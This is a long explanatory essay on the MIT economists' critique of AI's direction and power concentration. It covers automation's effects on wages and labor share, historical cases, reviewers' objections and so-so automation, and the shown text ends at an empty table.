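# The MIT Economists' Critique of AI: The Direction of Technology and the Concentration of Power

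## Who makes this critique and what it claims

The MIT economists' critique of AI is a body of work by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, David Autor and several co-authors about who decides what AI is for. They argue that AI could develop in many directions and that a small group of technology leaders is now choosing the direction. They think these leaders are building AI mainly to replace and monitor people. They expect this to do little for most people's incomes while concentrating wealth and political power.

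None of them opposes technology as such. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson write that "we are greatly better off than our ancestors" and credit science for much of the improvement, as MIT News reported in *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023). They criticize the direction of technology, meaning which kinds people develop and for what use, not how fast it advances. They argue partly against their own profession. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, slides for a World Bank talk, Acemoglu (2026) lists three assumptions that economists usually make about new technology and that he doubts: that policy does not determine it, that the most revolutionary inventions are inevitable, and that society always gains from them, perhaps after some turbulence.

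### The people and their center

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson direct MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work. According to MIT, an earlier initiative in the economics department became part of the new center in July 2025 with a gift from the Stone Foundation. At the center's public launch on November 3, 2025, Acemoglu spoke in a baseball cap with "pro-worker AI" on it. According to MIT News' *Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work Launches*, the center studies how worse jobs and fewer openings for workers without a college degree contribute to inequality of income and wealth.

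Acemoglu wrote or co-wrote every main work in this critique, and the broadest claims are his. He became known for studying political institutions, often with the political scientist James Robinson. In their book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they present liberty as an outcome of social struggle that is never assured, and Acemoglu thinks about technology in much the same way. In a 2023 interview with the podcast Democracy Paradox, *Daron Acemoglu on Technology and the Struggle for Shared Prosperity*, he said that "technology is what you make it to be" and that today's comforts came from a long fight over institutions and the balance of power.

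Johnson, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, had earlier written about reforming finance (*13 Bankers*, 2010) and, with Jonathan Gruber, about public investment in science (*Jump-Starting America*, 2019). He emphasizes design and what governments can do. He told MIT News that people who think they cannot refuse a new technology can still channel it, and he insists that this point is not partisan.

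Autor is the labor economist of the three. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Meet the Team* page, he studies how technological change and globalization affect skill demands, earnings, job polarization (the thinning out of middle-wage work) and elections. He is mainly concerned with expertise, the specific know-how that a piece of work requires, and with what happens to people's pay when a machine makes their know-how cheap.

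Pascual Restrepo, formerly at Boston University and now at Yale, has supplied much of the formal theory and measurement. He and Acemoglu built the models of automation that the critique is based on, and he has studied industrial robots, wages and the reasons firms automate. Asuman Ozdaglar, an MIT electrical engineer and computer scientist, works with Acemoglu on how AI affects what people learn and know. In February 2026, she, Acemoglu and Dingwen Kong released a theoretical paper, "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse". According to joseluischavezcalva's newsletter post *Knowledge Collapse*, AI agents in their model can improve each person's decisions while discouraging the human effort that maintains a society's shared knowledge.

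The differences in emphasis affect which claims can be attributed to the group. Autor did not co-write *Harms of AI* or *Power and Progress*, which contain the fullest case about surveillance, propaganda and democracy. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), which all three directors wrote, is mostly about wages and expertise, and it discusses the danger to democracy only briefly, as a consequence of concentrated wealth. A reader could accept the labor economics without being convinced by the political argument.

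### The economic terms

The economic argument starts from the task, a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, and treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Automation moves a task from workers to machines or software. New tasks are work that did not exist before and that calls for human expertise, and they raise the demand for labor. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of electricians. A robot that installs cabling in commercial buildings would automate something electricians do now. Ethernet, fiber optics and lighting that responds to occupancy created new tasks, because somebody had to learn to plan, install and maintain them. The three economists also cite an estimate, from work by Autor and others, that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had an occupational specialty that did not exist in 1940.

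Restrepo, in a review of the research, describes two effects of automating a task. The productivity effect is that production becomes cheaper, and part of that gain can come back to workers as new demand for labor elsewhere. The displacement effect is that the people who used to do the task lose that work. Which effect is larger depends on the case, so automation may raise wages or lower them.

Its effect on the labor share is more definite. The labor share is the part of national income, or of an industry's value added, that goes to workers. With *w* for the average wage, *L* for the number of workers and *Y* for value added, it is

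labor share = *wL* / *Y* = *w* / (*Y*/*L*),

that is, the wage divided by value added per worker. Suppose value added per worker rises from 100 to 150 and the wage from 60 to 75. Workers are better off, yet their share has dropped from 60 percent to 50. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks*, conclude that automation always reduces the labor share in value added, even where it raises productivity. In American manufacturing, by the figures in the 2026 paper, the share fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. Over the same years labor's share of national income slipped from 58 to 52 percent.

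Acemoglu thinks that famous economists confuse two meanings of productivity: output per worker, *Y*/*L*, and marginal productivity, the extra output that one more worker would add. He told Democracy Paradox an old joke about the factory of the future, which employs a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the machines. Output per worker in that factory is enormous, but the marginal productivity of the man, or of anyone the owner might hire next, is close to nothing. In a competitive market, marginal productivity, rather than output per worker, gives an employer a reason to hire and to bid up pay. The joke illustrates Acemoglu and Johnson's objection to what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages.

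Wages also depend on bargaining. Worker rents are pay above what a worker could earn in the next best job. If only a firm's experienced staff know how to make its hit product, they can probably earn rents. Managers then have a motive to make them replaceable, because the rents would go to shareholders instead. That motive has little to do with efficiency.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work, though definitions vary. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu and colleagues use a stronger definition, machines that exceed all human capabilities, and doubt that such machines are anywhere near. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.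 Reviewing *Power and Progress* for Bloomberg, Adrian Wooldridge wrote that Acemoglu and Johnson worry less about AI blowing up the world than about its strengthening existing surveillance, labor substitution and emotional manipulation.

### The main works

The critique's technical foundation is a series of papers by Acemoglu and Restrepo. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) set out the task framework. The papers that applied it, with dates from the MIT Stone Center's *Pascual Restrepo* page, are "Robots and Jobs" (spring 2020), "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" (spring 2020), "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality" (2022), and "Automation and Rent Dissipation" (2024), which is about firms that automate the work of well-paid staff.

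The critique's turn from automation in general to AI in particular is clearest in *Harms of AI* (Acemoglu, 2021), an essay from before ChatGPT. Acemoglu argued that if AI stayed on its course without regulation, it might damage competition, privacy, consumer choice and political discourse, and bring excessive automation with lower wages and little gain in productivity. He attributed these harms to how companies and governments were using and developing AI against workers and citizens, and said that none were inherent in the technology. *Power and Progress*, published in May 2023, set the argument in a thousand years of history.

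In 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel memorial prize in economics to Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity" (*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024*, 2024). Press coverage of the AI debate regularly introduces Acemoglu as a Nobel laureate, but the prize was for research on why some countries are rich and others poor, and neither AI nor automation appears in the citation. The laureates had found that institutions which exploit the population do not bring prosperity, and Acemoglu and Johnson now ask a similar question about the institutions that govern technology.

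*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, published in February 2026, moved from diagnosis to an alternative, AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Acemoglu's *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026), published on August 11, ties the troubles of liberal democracy to its failure to keep delivering shared prosperity. That month he also distanced himself from people who deny that AI works. He told Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that you must "have your head in the sand" to call current models stochastic parrots, and he praised what the models were doing in mathematics.

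Acemoglu's most recent formulation is from the fall of 2026, when he began posting questions about AI on Twitter. The economist Joshua Gans answered them one by one and collected the results in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). Acemoglu first asked whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", his term for capable but unreliable AI that comes from training on narrow, easily gamed measures. Gans also quotes Acemoglu's reply to those who say that AI models act against human objectives: "Which humans? Whose objectives?"

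### The argument in five premises

The argument rests on five premises. They are separable, and someone may well accept the first few and reject the rest.

1. People choose the direction of technology. The same scientific knowledge can go into tools that replace workers or into tools that let workers do more.

2. Those who hold power and can offer a persuasive vision make the choice. Acemoglu thinks that in rich democracies persuasion now counts for more than force, which stays in the background.

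3. The people choosing today favor automation, data collection and the pursuit of AGI. Large technology companies earn their money from business software and from advertising, and much of the AI field treats AGI as its highest goal.

4. Their choice brings weak productivity gains, more inequality, more surveillance and a weaker democracy. Acemoglu and Johnson add that the economic and the political damage reinforce each other.

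5. Countervailing power and public policy can change the direction. Countervailing power is organized power, such as unions, voters, courts and the press, that can check those who control a technology. In Acemoglu's reading of the Industrial Revolution, workers' lives improved from the 1830s on because of political reform, labor organization and a redirection of technology, and no market mechanism would have done it automatically.

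The economists are fairly open about how firm the later premises are. On the third, Acemoglu and colleagues concede that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI development goes into automation. They rely on anecdotal evidence and call their view of what firms adopt an "informal assessment". Their confidence also varies between two versions of the same paper. In the version from the Hamilton Project, a policy program at the Brookings Institution, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in the abstract of the working paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write that the failures "may lead to underinvestment".

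Acemoglu qualifies the fourth premise most plainly, writing in the abstract of *Harms of AI* that "there is no conclusive evidence suggesting that these costs are imminent or substantial." He wanted people to understand the potential harms early because they might become hard or impossible to reverse. That is a reasonable ground for precaution, but the essay doesn't prove that AI is already doing the harm it describes. Five years later, the stronger evidence still concerns older technology. The wage losses in his World Bank slides are from automation between 1980 and 2016. He told Lichtenberg in August 2026 that he saw little evidence of wide AI adoption outside coding and that employment in customer service had barely changed. Extending the findings on robots and office software to AI is an inference, and its strength depends largely on whether AI resembles them.

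Acemoglu was even blunter about the fifth premise. When Democracy Paradox asked him which policies would bring back shared prosperity, he called the subject "our weakest point" because nobody has a simple solution.

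## Technology's direction as a choice made by the powerful

In the early twentieth century, discoveries by the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch led to both synthetic fertilizer and stronger explosives. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, uses this example to show how much two products of the same science can differ in social value. More money for chemistry would have increased the pace of the science, but the direction of the technology depended on how much effort went into fertilizer and how much into explosives.

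Acemoglu and Johnson reject strict technological determinism, the view that technology follows one path and that society can only adapt. They write in *Power and Progress* that technology has no "preordained direction", and Acemoglu repeated the point about AI in a July 2026 Atlantic essay, *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*. He and Johnson assume that more than one path was feasible, and that incentives, institutions and beliefs determined which one people took. The paths need not have been equally easy, and Acemoglu (2023) acknowledges in *Technology and inequality in the past and the future* that digital breakthroughs may have made automation technically easier.

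Some of the evidence comes from countries that had similar machines. Acemoglu and Johnson (2022), in *Power and Progress*, a lecture that preceded the book of the same name, note that German and Japanese manufacturers automated quickly but also created technical tasks and retrained their workers, while American firms did not. Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, an otherwise critical review from 2023, finds such comparisons compelling. The economist and blogger Noah Smith objects in Noahpinion's *Book review* (2024) that Japanese manufacturing wages have been falling since the early 1990s. Falling wages make Japan a poor model for pay, but its firms still organized the work differently from American ones.

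Aragao's *Review of "Power and Progress"* objects instead that technology is too predictable to count as a choice, because market forces and political realities often let us foresee which technologies firms will adopt. This is often true, but a forecast based on prices holds only until prices change, and governments can change them.

### The productivity bandwagon

In the productivity bandwagon, a new technology lets firms produce more with each worker, which makes production more profitable, so firms want to expand. To expand they need more workers, and when many firms try to hire at once, they bid up wages. Acemoglu and Johnson describe this chain mainly to show where it fails. The reviewer for City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, instead reads it as their own theory of wages and calls it half the story, because people also raise their pay by learning new skills.

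It can break at the hiring step, because marginal productivity need not rise with output per worker, as in the joke about the man and the dog. Economists often assume a form of production in which the two always move together. In the Cobb-Douglas form, with *K* for capital, *L* for workers, *A* for the level of technology and *s* for a number between 0 and 1,

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1−*s*) × *L*^*s*,

and the extra output from one more worker is

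*s* × (*Y*/*L*).

As long as *s* stays fixed, a 30 percent rise in output per worker raises marginal productivity by 30 percent, and wages rise with it. But in the simplest version of the task model that Acemoglu built with Restrepo, *s* is the share of tasks that people still perform, and automation lowers it. Suppose output per worker is 100 and people do 60 percent of the tasks, so that a competitive wage is 60. Machines then take over a third of the workers' tasks. Output per worker rises 30 percent to 130, but *s* drops to 0.4, so the wage falls 13 percent to 52.

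With a larger gain (anything above 150 in this example), workers would have been better off. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe how automation can raise wages in practice. Cheaper goods may sell so well that firms hire more people for the tasks they have not automated, or industries that supply or use those goods may expand. New tasks are the more powerful remedy, because they raise *s* again.

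Productivity gains can also fail to raise wages at the last step, where firms are supposed to compete for workers. If employers agree not to hire each other's staff, or the law forbids workers to organize, employers can keep most of the gain. Where employers can use force, wages may even fall as productivity rises.

### How a market can choose a poor direction

Economists widely accept that markets may produce too little research. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu argues that markets can also direct research toward the wrong technologies. In his model, scientists work on whichever of two competing technologies, such as clean and dirty energy, will earn them more.

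Market size helps determine which technologies get developed. An aging population, for example, makes some medicines more profitable to develop than others. A drug with more buyers may also help more people, so the pursuit of profit distorts innovation only when profit and social benefit diverge.

Private profit and social benefit diverge when a technology has external effects, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people outside the sale. If nobody charges for carbon emissions, inventors will put too much effort into engines that burn fossil fuel. Acemoglu thinks something similar happens with automation, because the wage a firm saves can be higher than what the worker's time costs society.

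Markups, the gap between price and production cost, also distort research. Acemoglu's example is Yervoy, a melanoma drug approved in 2011. Bristol-Myers Squibb priced the treatment at $120,000, and it extends life by about four months. Cures tend to carry higher markups than prevention, so they attract more research than their health benefits justify.

Path dependence can then make a lead last. In the model, the number of new machines that *S* scientists invent in a field is proportional to

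*S*^(1/(1−δ)),

where δ measures how much the scientists in a field help one another. With δ at zero, twice as many scientists invent twice as many machines. With δ at one half, they invent four times as many. Each scientist takes the others' choices as given, so few will move alone to a neglected field, even one that would do more good if many went together. When Acemoglu extends the model over time, past advances in a field make the next ones easier.

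He also lists distortions that he does not try to measure. Researchers may pursue the work their peers admire, prices may not reflect how much society cares about inequality, and firms may fail to coordinate on a better approach. To estimate the distortions from external effects and markups, he re-estimates three earlier studies, on automation, medical research and car engines, and combines the results with rough figures for social costs. He concludes that the distortions could be sizable and calls the evidence suggestive.

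This is a good argument that markets can get the direction of technology wrong, but it gives less support to the premise that powerful people choose that direction. Unpriced carbon and high markups would distort the choices of many small competing firms just as much, even if there were no elite and nobody planned the outcome.

### Vision and persuasion

Acemoglu and Johnson explain the role of the powerful through "vision", a shared idea of what technology is for. In their account of computing, the early hackers disliked IBM and wanted machines that would give workers more autonomy. A later generation wanted software "designed by geniuses" to reorganize the corporation, which often meant relying less on low-skill workers. They argue that the second vision won with help from weaker unions and the Friedman doctrine, the idea that a business's only responsibility is to make profits. They see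 a similar vision in AI, where many researchers most admire algorithms that match people at human tasks. In a 2026 paper with Autor, they count a "pervasive pro-automation ideology" among the market failures.

The best evidence that such ideas influence managers, rather than merely justify what was profitable anyway, is a 2022 study by Acemoglu, He and le Maire, which Acemoglu and Johnson summarize in their lecture. It tracks firms that appointed a manager with a business-school education. Five years later, average wages were 6.7 percent lower in the American firms, and labor's share of sales was 1.8 percentage points lower. In Denmark, hourly wages were 2.8 percent lower. The new managers had not made their firms more productive, but had stopped sharing rents with the workers. What managers learn to believe therefore seems to affect pay. However, the study is evidence about how firms divide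 their income, and it doesn't show that the managers chose different technologies.

Smith's more basic objection is to the book's definition of power as the ability to achieve one's objectives. Under this definition, if two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. Smith says the concept explains nothing if it applies to every outcome. He also finds it odd to put success in a free debate in the same category as slavery, especially since the authors admit that luck plays a large part in which ideas spread. The political scientist Henry Farrell defended the book in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024). In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Power, Persuasion, and Influence in The Valley* (2024), he answers that some kinds of people are systematically more likely to get a hearing than others, and that it is reasonable to call this asymmetry power.

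Farrell's version is better than the book's definition because researchers can test it. They could measure who gets access to ministers and newspapers before a decision, then check whether access predicts the result. Acemoglu and Johnson mostly argue from historical examples instead.

### Medieval farming

Better plows, smarter crop rotation, wider use of horses and improved mills made farming more productive in medieval and early modern Europe. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, almost none of the benefit reached the peasants. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, the nobility took the gains and used them to build cathedrals while peasants stayed close to starvation.

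City Journal's reviewer objects that Acemoglu and Johnson play down government coercion. The king's courts enforced the rules that tied peasants to a lord, and monasteries held local monopolies over mills. Acemoglu and Johnson could accept nearly all of this, since coercion is one of the kinds of power they have in mind. But the objection does limit what the case can show. Because peasants could not leave or bargain, better plows did not help them, and that outcome did not require anyone to choose the wrong kind of plow. The case therefore supports the claim about bargaining power but has little bearing on the direction of technology.

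### British textiles

British cotton is the case Acemoglu and Johnson work out in most detail, and it includes both a success and a failure. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labor in the early 1700s. By about 1795, power-assisted machines had cut that to 300. Spinners rioted in 1779, but the protests soon died down because cheap yarn increased the demand for handloom weavers, who were doing very well, and many former spinners became weavers. From about 1780 to 1800, workers shared in the gains from higher productivity, as the "productivity bandwagon" predicts.

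Then factory owners began to install power looms. There were about 2,400 in Britain in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833. A handloom weaver's average weekly wage fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while factory workers in cotton stayed at around 120. Adjusted for prices, the weavers' pay more than halved in those fourteen years. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy, on average, 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820.

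Few weavers had better work to go to. Spinning was already mechanized, and the weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820. Workers could not legally bargain together, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Factory owners agreed not to hire people who had quit another local employer. Some weavers who might have found factory work didn't want it, and one spoke of "a discipline that a hand-loom weaver can never submit to".

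The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* withdrawing that opinion. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) says he changed his mind after he saw the weavers' wages collapse. The 2024 paper says only that the collapse likely influenced him.

The weavers' misery is undisputed, but the power loom doesn't explain its timing very well. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton were already falling after 1800, when almost nobody used power looms. Even in 1820 there were some 240,000 handloom weavers, more than twenty for every factory weaver. E. H. Hunt, a historian whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote in support, dates the decisive effect of mechanized weaving to after 1820. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and the number of handloom weavers had more than doubled since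 1788. Competition among them probably explains a good part of the early fall in wages. The power loom better explains why wages never recovered and were down to 75 pence by 1830.

### The dispute over British wages

In their 2022 lecture, Acemoglu and Johnson said that British workers' average real incomes did not rise from the middle of the eighteenth century to the 1840s, though they acknowledged that this is debated. According to the introduction accompanying *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from their book, textile workers waited almost a hundred years for a raise.

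Economic historians have argued for decades about how much real wages rose. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that they nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein disputed this in 1998, estimating a rise of only 12 percent from 1780 to 1840. Gregory Clark later estimated a larger rise, and Robert Allen combined parts of Feinstein's and Clark's work into a series close to Feinstein's. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda made another estimate from farm wages in each county. The table shows the real wage increases that Acemoglu and Johnson report from these series.

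| Estimate | 1770–1833 | 1815–1851 |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 21% | 21% |
| Allen | – | 25% |
| Clark | 40% | 51% |
| Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda | 8–13% | – |

Feinstein and Clark nearly agree on money wages but differ on prices, especially on how much weight to give bread. Feinstein assumed that working families spent about 30 percent of their budget on bread and flour. Clark at first assumed 18.5 percent, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, and he later raised the figure. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index, which uses 28.5 percent. All three series show stagnation until 1815, and historians broadly agree that wages rose steadily from the mid or late 1830s.

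"A century of stagnant pay" therefore overstates the case. Real wages rose by a quarter between 1815 and 1851 in the authors' own preferred series. But even Clark's 40 percent rise over 63 years is only about half a percent a year, and people were working longer hours. A fair reading is that wages were flat or grew very slowly for about half a century.

The cause of the slow growth is harder to settle. Smith quotes the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who estimated in 2020 that real wages rose by about 12 percent and output per worker by about 16 percent between 1770 and 1820. Profits grew as a share of national income, but mostly at the expense of landowners, and labor's share changed little. If Crafts is right, wages roughly kept up with productivity, which was itself growing slowly. War, bad harvests and a fast-growing population also held down living standards.

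Cotton made up only 7 to 8 percent of the British economy in 1811–1813, so automation there could have ruined the weavers without much changing labor's share of national income. For the same reason, it can't explain much of the stagnation in other workers' pay. The textile case shows that machines can hurt a large group of workers for decades and that other industries may fail to make up for the harm, but it is weaker evidence that automation held back the whole country.

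### Electrified factories

Electricity is the economists' main example of a better direction for technology. The IMF (2025) classes it as a general-purpose technology, one with many uses that raises productivity across the economy. *Power and Progress* describes how electric power let factories install specialized machines and rearrange production around them. Firms hired engineers and managers to plan these changes, and blue-collar workers took on new tasks such as welding and punching. Higher output also created jobs in wholesale and retail.

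Most workers did not share fully in the gains at first. Inequality rose early in the twentieth century, which Acemoglu and Johnson attribute partly to a weak labor movement. The New Deal strengthened labor in the 1930s, and in the decades after the Second World War, low-skill workers' pay grew at least as fast as pay at the top. This fits their view that workers need both useful new tasks and bargaining power. Acemoglu adds that unions and minimum wages could not have produced this wage growth alone, because without new tasks, expensive labor would have given firms another reason to automate.

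Smith asks how we know that electricity created more work than it removed, since it replaced candle makers and a great deal of housework. He suspects that the authors look at wages first, then label a technology good or bad for workers accordingly. Acemoglu and Restrepo partly answer this objection for later periods. They estimated how much work automation displaced and how much new tasks restored in American industries, and found that their estimates were consistent with separate measures of both. Displacement and new tasks were roughly in balance from 1947 to 1987, but after that displacement sped up and new tasks slowed down. However, these estimates begin after most factories had electrified.

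No one in this case chose electric machinery because it would be good for workers, either. Smith says he found no example in the book of a union or government pushing a company toward a different technology for that reason. The closest example is the United Auto Workers' fight with General Motors over computer-controlled machine tools, in which the union tried to ensure that machine operators gained new skills and tasks. Smith counts that as training. It seems fairer to say that the union changed how the company used a machine that engineers had already designed. Such changes are part of technology's direction, but a smaller part than the book's rhetoric suggests.

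### Selected cases and long-run gains

Several reviewers think Acemoglu and Johnson picked cases to suit their argument. Smith's best counterexamples are China and Bangladesh. Both industrialized with descendants of the British textile machines, and incomes rose quickly in both, tripling in Bangladesh since 1990. This supports Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that a machine alone doesn't determine what happens to workers, but it weakens their explanation of Britain, where they blame the automating character of the machinery. City Journal's reviewer adds that cheap cloth must have created work for merchants, mechanics and dockers, much as railways created work in other industries. Judging by Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, such jobs were too few to raise wages elsewhere. Coal miners, for instance, earned about the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800.

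Broader data would help more than more examples, but Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) write that systematic evidence on how technology affects the demand for labor over the long run "remains limited".

Another common objection is that long-run gains make up for the earlier harm. Smith observes that by 1970 nearly everyone who wanted work still had it, at far higher wages than in 1870. Acemoglu and Johnson grant the gains but reply that such gains can take longer than a working life to arrive. They attribute British workers' prosperity after 1850 to changed conditions, as railways and heavy industry created new tasks, more men gained the vote, and Parliament recognized trade unions in 1871. Smith partly agrees, crediting taxes, welfare states and labor laws with addressing the inequality that industrial technology brought. The remaining disagreement is whether anyone also needed to change the technology.

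### Whether anyone can tell in advance

Smith had made his strongest argument a year earlier, in Noahpinion's *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers*. He thought that someone in 1870 who knew that electricity, cars, telephones and mass production were coming could not have sorted them into technologies that would replace workers and technologies that would help them, even with a modern economist's tools. That person could have named some jobs that each invention would destroy and guessed at some it would create, but could not have predicted how many there would be or what they would pay. Experts on AI have done no better. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but by 2022 there was a shortage of them.

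Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one person's task can make another person more productive, so a developer's intention to automate is a poor guide to who will gain.

In his own criticism of *Power and Progress*, Gans accepts that people choose technology's direction and worries about how unevenly power is distributed, but he disputes two of the book's assumptions about AI. The first is that productivity gains will be small. In 2023 he pointed to programmers whose output had risen by as much as 50 percent with an AI assistant. The second is that managers will undervalue what experienced workers know, and he saw no evidence of that. He argued that reorganizing a business around AI is hard, so firms will do it only where the gain is large. If he is right, the forecast of small gains is wrong, but the claim that people choose technology's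 direction is unaffected.

Smith's argument does threaten that claim, at least as a guide to action, because a choice isn't worth much if nobody can make it knowingly. The authors answer that nobody has to rank inventions one by one. They complain of an "unbalanced portfolio" with too much automation and surveillance, and say bureaucrats are not going to design algorithms. Acemoglu makes the same point more precisely in *Distorted Innovation*: a government that can measure an external cost can correct for it without picking winners. For example, it can tax carbon without knowing which clean engine will succeed.

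The comparison with carbon is only partly convincing. One can measure exhaust emissions, but the authors concede in the book that the effects of digital technology on wages and inequality are "much harder" to determine. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans likewise asks economists to identify what the market fails to price before they promote any kind of AI.

Smith would rather subsidize wages than set up a panel to judge technologies. He wants firms, rather than officials, to guess which technologies will help workers. If entrepreneurs have any foresight, he writes, the subsidy will give them a reason to create tools that let them hire more people. His proposal assumes that inventors respond to incentives and policy can change what they build, which is most of what Acemoglu and Johnson mean by calling direction a choice.

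## So-so automation and why firms adopt too much of it

Acemoglu and Restrepo think firms install many profitable machines that add little to what the economy produces, and some that reduce it. This matters for Smith's proposal to leave the choice of technology to firms and pay them to hire, which works well if the machines that make money for a firm are also generally good for the economy.

### Three effects on the demand for labor

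In papers from 2018 and 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo measure the demand for labor by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers. The wage bill equals value added times the labor share. Automation raises value added (the productivity effect) but lowers the labor share (the displacement effect). New tasks raise value added too, and they raise the labor share by bringing people back into production (the reinstatement effect).

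In the simplest version of the model, the labor share *s* equals the share of tasks that people perform. For small changes,

growth of the wage bill ≈ *g* − *a*/*s* + *n*/*s*,

where *g* is the growth of value added, *a* the share of all tasks that machines take over, and *n* the share that people gain through new tasks. Suppose people perform 60 percent of tasks and machines take over 6 percentage points of them. The displacement effect is 6/60, or 10 percent. Unless value added grows by about as much, or people gain new tasks, employers end up spending less on labor. The formula leaves open whether workers feel this as lower wages or as fewer jobs.

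Automation may not raise value added enough to offset the displacement of workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about "brilliant" technologies than about "so-so" ones, which displace workers but are barely cheaper or better than the workers they replace. A brilliant technology may displace just as many people, but it raises productivity much more.

Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019) used the term more loosely, for recent automation in general. Acemoglu had complained in an interview that this automation was destroying jobs without creating new tasks, whereas the assembly line had created new tasks for machinists, engineers and financiers. That is a different complaint, since a machine can save a lot of money and still create no new tasks.

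### A firm that replaces ten workers

Suppose a firm employs 100 workers at $20 an hour and has no other costs. Machines then replace ten of them. If the machines cost $19 for each hour of labor they replace, the firm's hourly costs fall 0.5 percent, from $2,000 to $1,990. If the machines cost $5, the firm's costs fall 7.5 percent, to $1,850.

What happens to employment then depends on the customers. Assume that the firm lowers its price by the same percentage as its costs, that the wage stays at $20, and that machines go on doing a tenth of the work as the firm grows. The elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of 2, a price cut of 1 percent raises sales by about 2 percent. The firm then needs

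90 × (old cost / new cost)^ε

workers. At an elasticity of 2, that is about 91 people with the $19 machines and about 105 with the $5 machines. The table gives the result for other elasticities.

| Elasticity of demand | Workers needed, machines at $19 | Workers needed, machines at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 94 |
| 1 | 90 | 97 |
| 2 | 91 | 105 |
| 3 | 91 | 114 |

To keep all 100 jobs, the firm with $5 machines needs a demand elasticity of about 1.35. With $19 machines it would need about 21, which hardly any product has. Even with free machines it would need at least 1. So very cheap automation can still shrink the adopting firm's workforce if customers don't want much more of the product.

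The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the firm keeps the savings as profit instead of cutting its price, it sells no more and needs 90 workers, whatever the machines cost. A single firm also faces a higher elasticity than its whole industry, because it can take customers from rivals, who then need fewer workers. But the example omits some gains. Customers who pay less for this product can spend more on others, and people are needed to build and repair the machines.

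How much a machine saves depends as much on the wage as on the machine's price. If the workers earned $30, the $19 machines would cut costs by 3.7 percent instead of 0.5. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this might explain why automation appears to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States. Those countries have aging workforces and are short of production workers, so each machine saves more. They use the same reasoning to reinterpret the historian John Habakkuk's argument that scarce labor helped the American economy outgrow Britain's in the nineteenth century. The reasoning also implies that so-so automation is partly self-perpetuating, because the next machine saves less if displacement holds wages down.

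### Self-checkout and automated phone service

The 2019 paper's main example is automated customer service. Acemoglu and Restrepo write that it displaced human representatives but is "generally deemed to be low-quality", so it probably raised productivity very little. A Robohub article about their later work on wages also mentions self-checkout machines.

Self-checkout fits the description in an odd way, because the machine takes the payment but the shopper does the scanning and bagging that a cashier used to do. Part of the store's saving therefore comes from shifting work to people it doesn't pay. Society saves less than the store does, unless shoppers like the machines because the line is shorter. Deciding whether self-checkout is so-so automation would require knowing the cashier hours saved, the cost of the machines and the staff who watch them, the losses from theft, and the value of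 customers' time.

Automated phone service raises a similar problem. A system that settles a simple request at two in the morning provides a service that a closed office couldn't, but one that makes callers repeat themselves until they give up shifts the burden onto them. Acemoglu and Restrepo rely on a general impression of poor quality and give no measured savings. Both examples are plausible, but neither is established. If phone systems came to understand callers well, they might displace the same clerks and no longer be so-so.

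### Displacement and new tasks in the American economy

Automation has displaced people on a very large scale without reducing the overall demand for labor. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual work, the labor share in American agriculture, then about a third of the economy, fell from 33 to 17 percent. But production shifted toward industry, where workers received a larger share of value added, and that share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo take that rise as a sign of new tasks in factories and, later, offices.

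They find nothing comparable in recent decades. The table shows their estimates of what drove the American wage bill per person after the Second World War. It leaves out two small effects, so the lines do not add up exactly.

| Contribution per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
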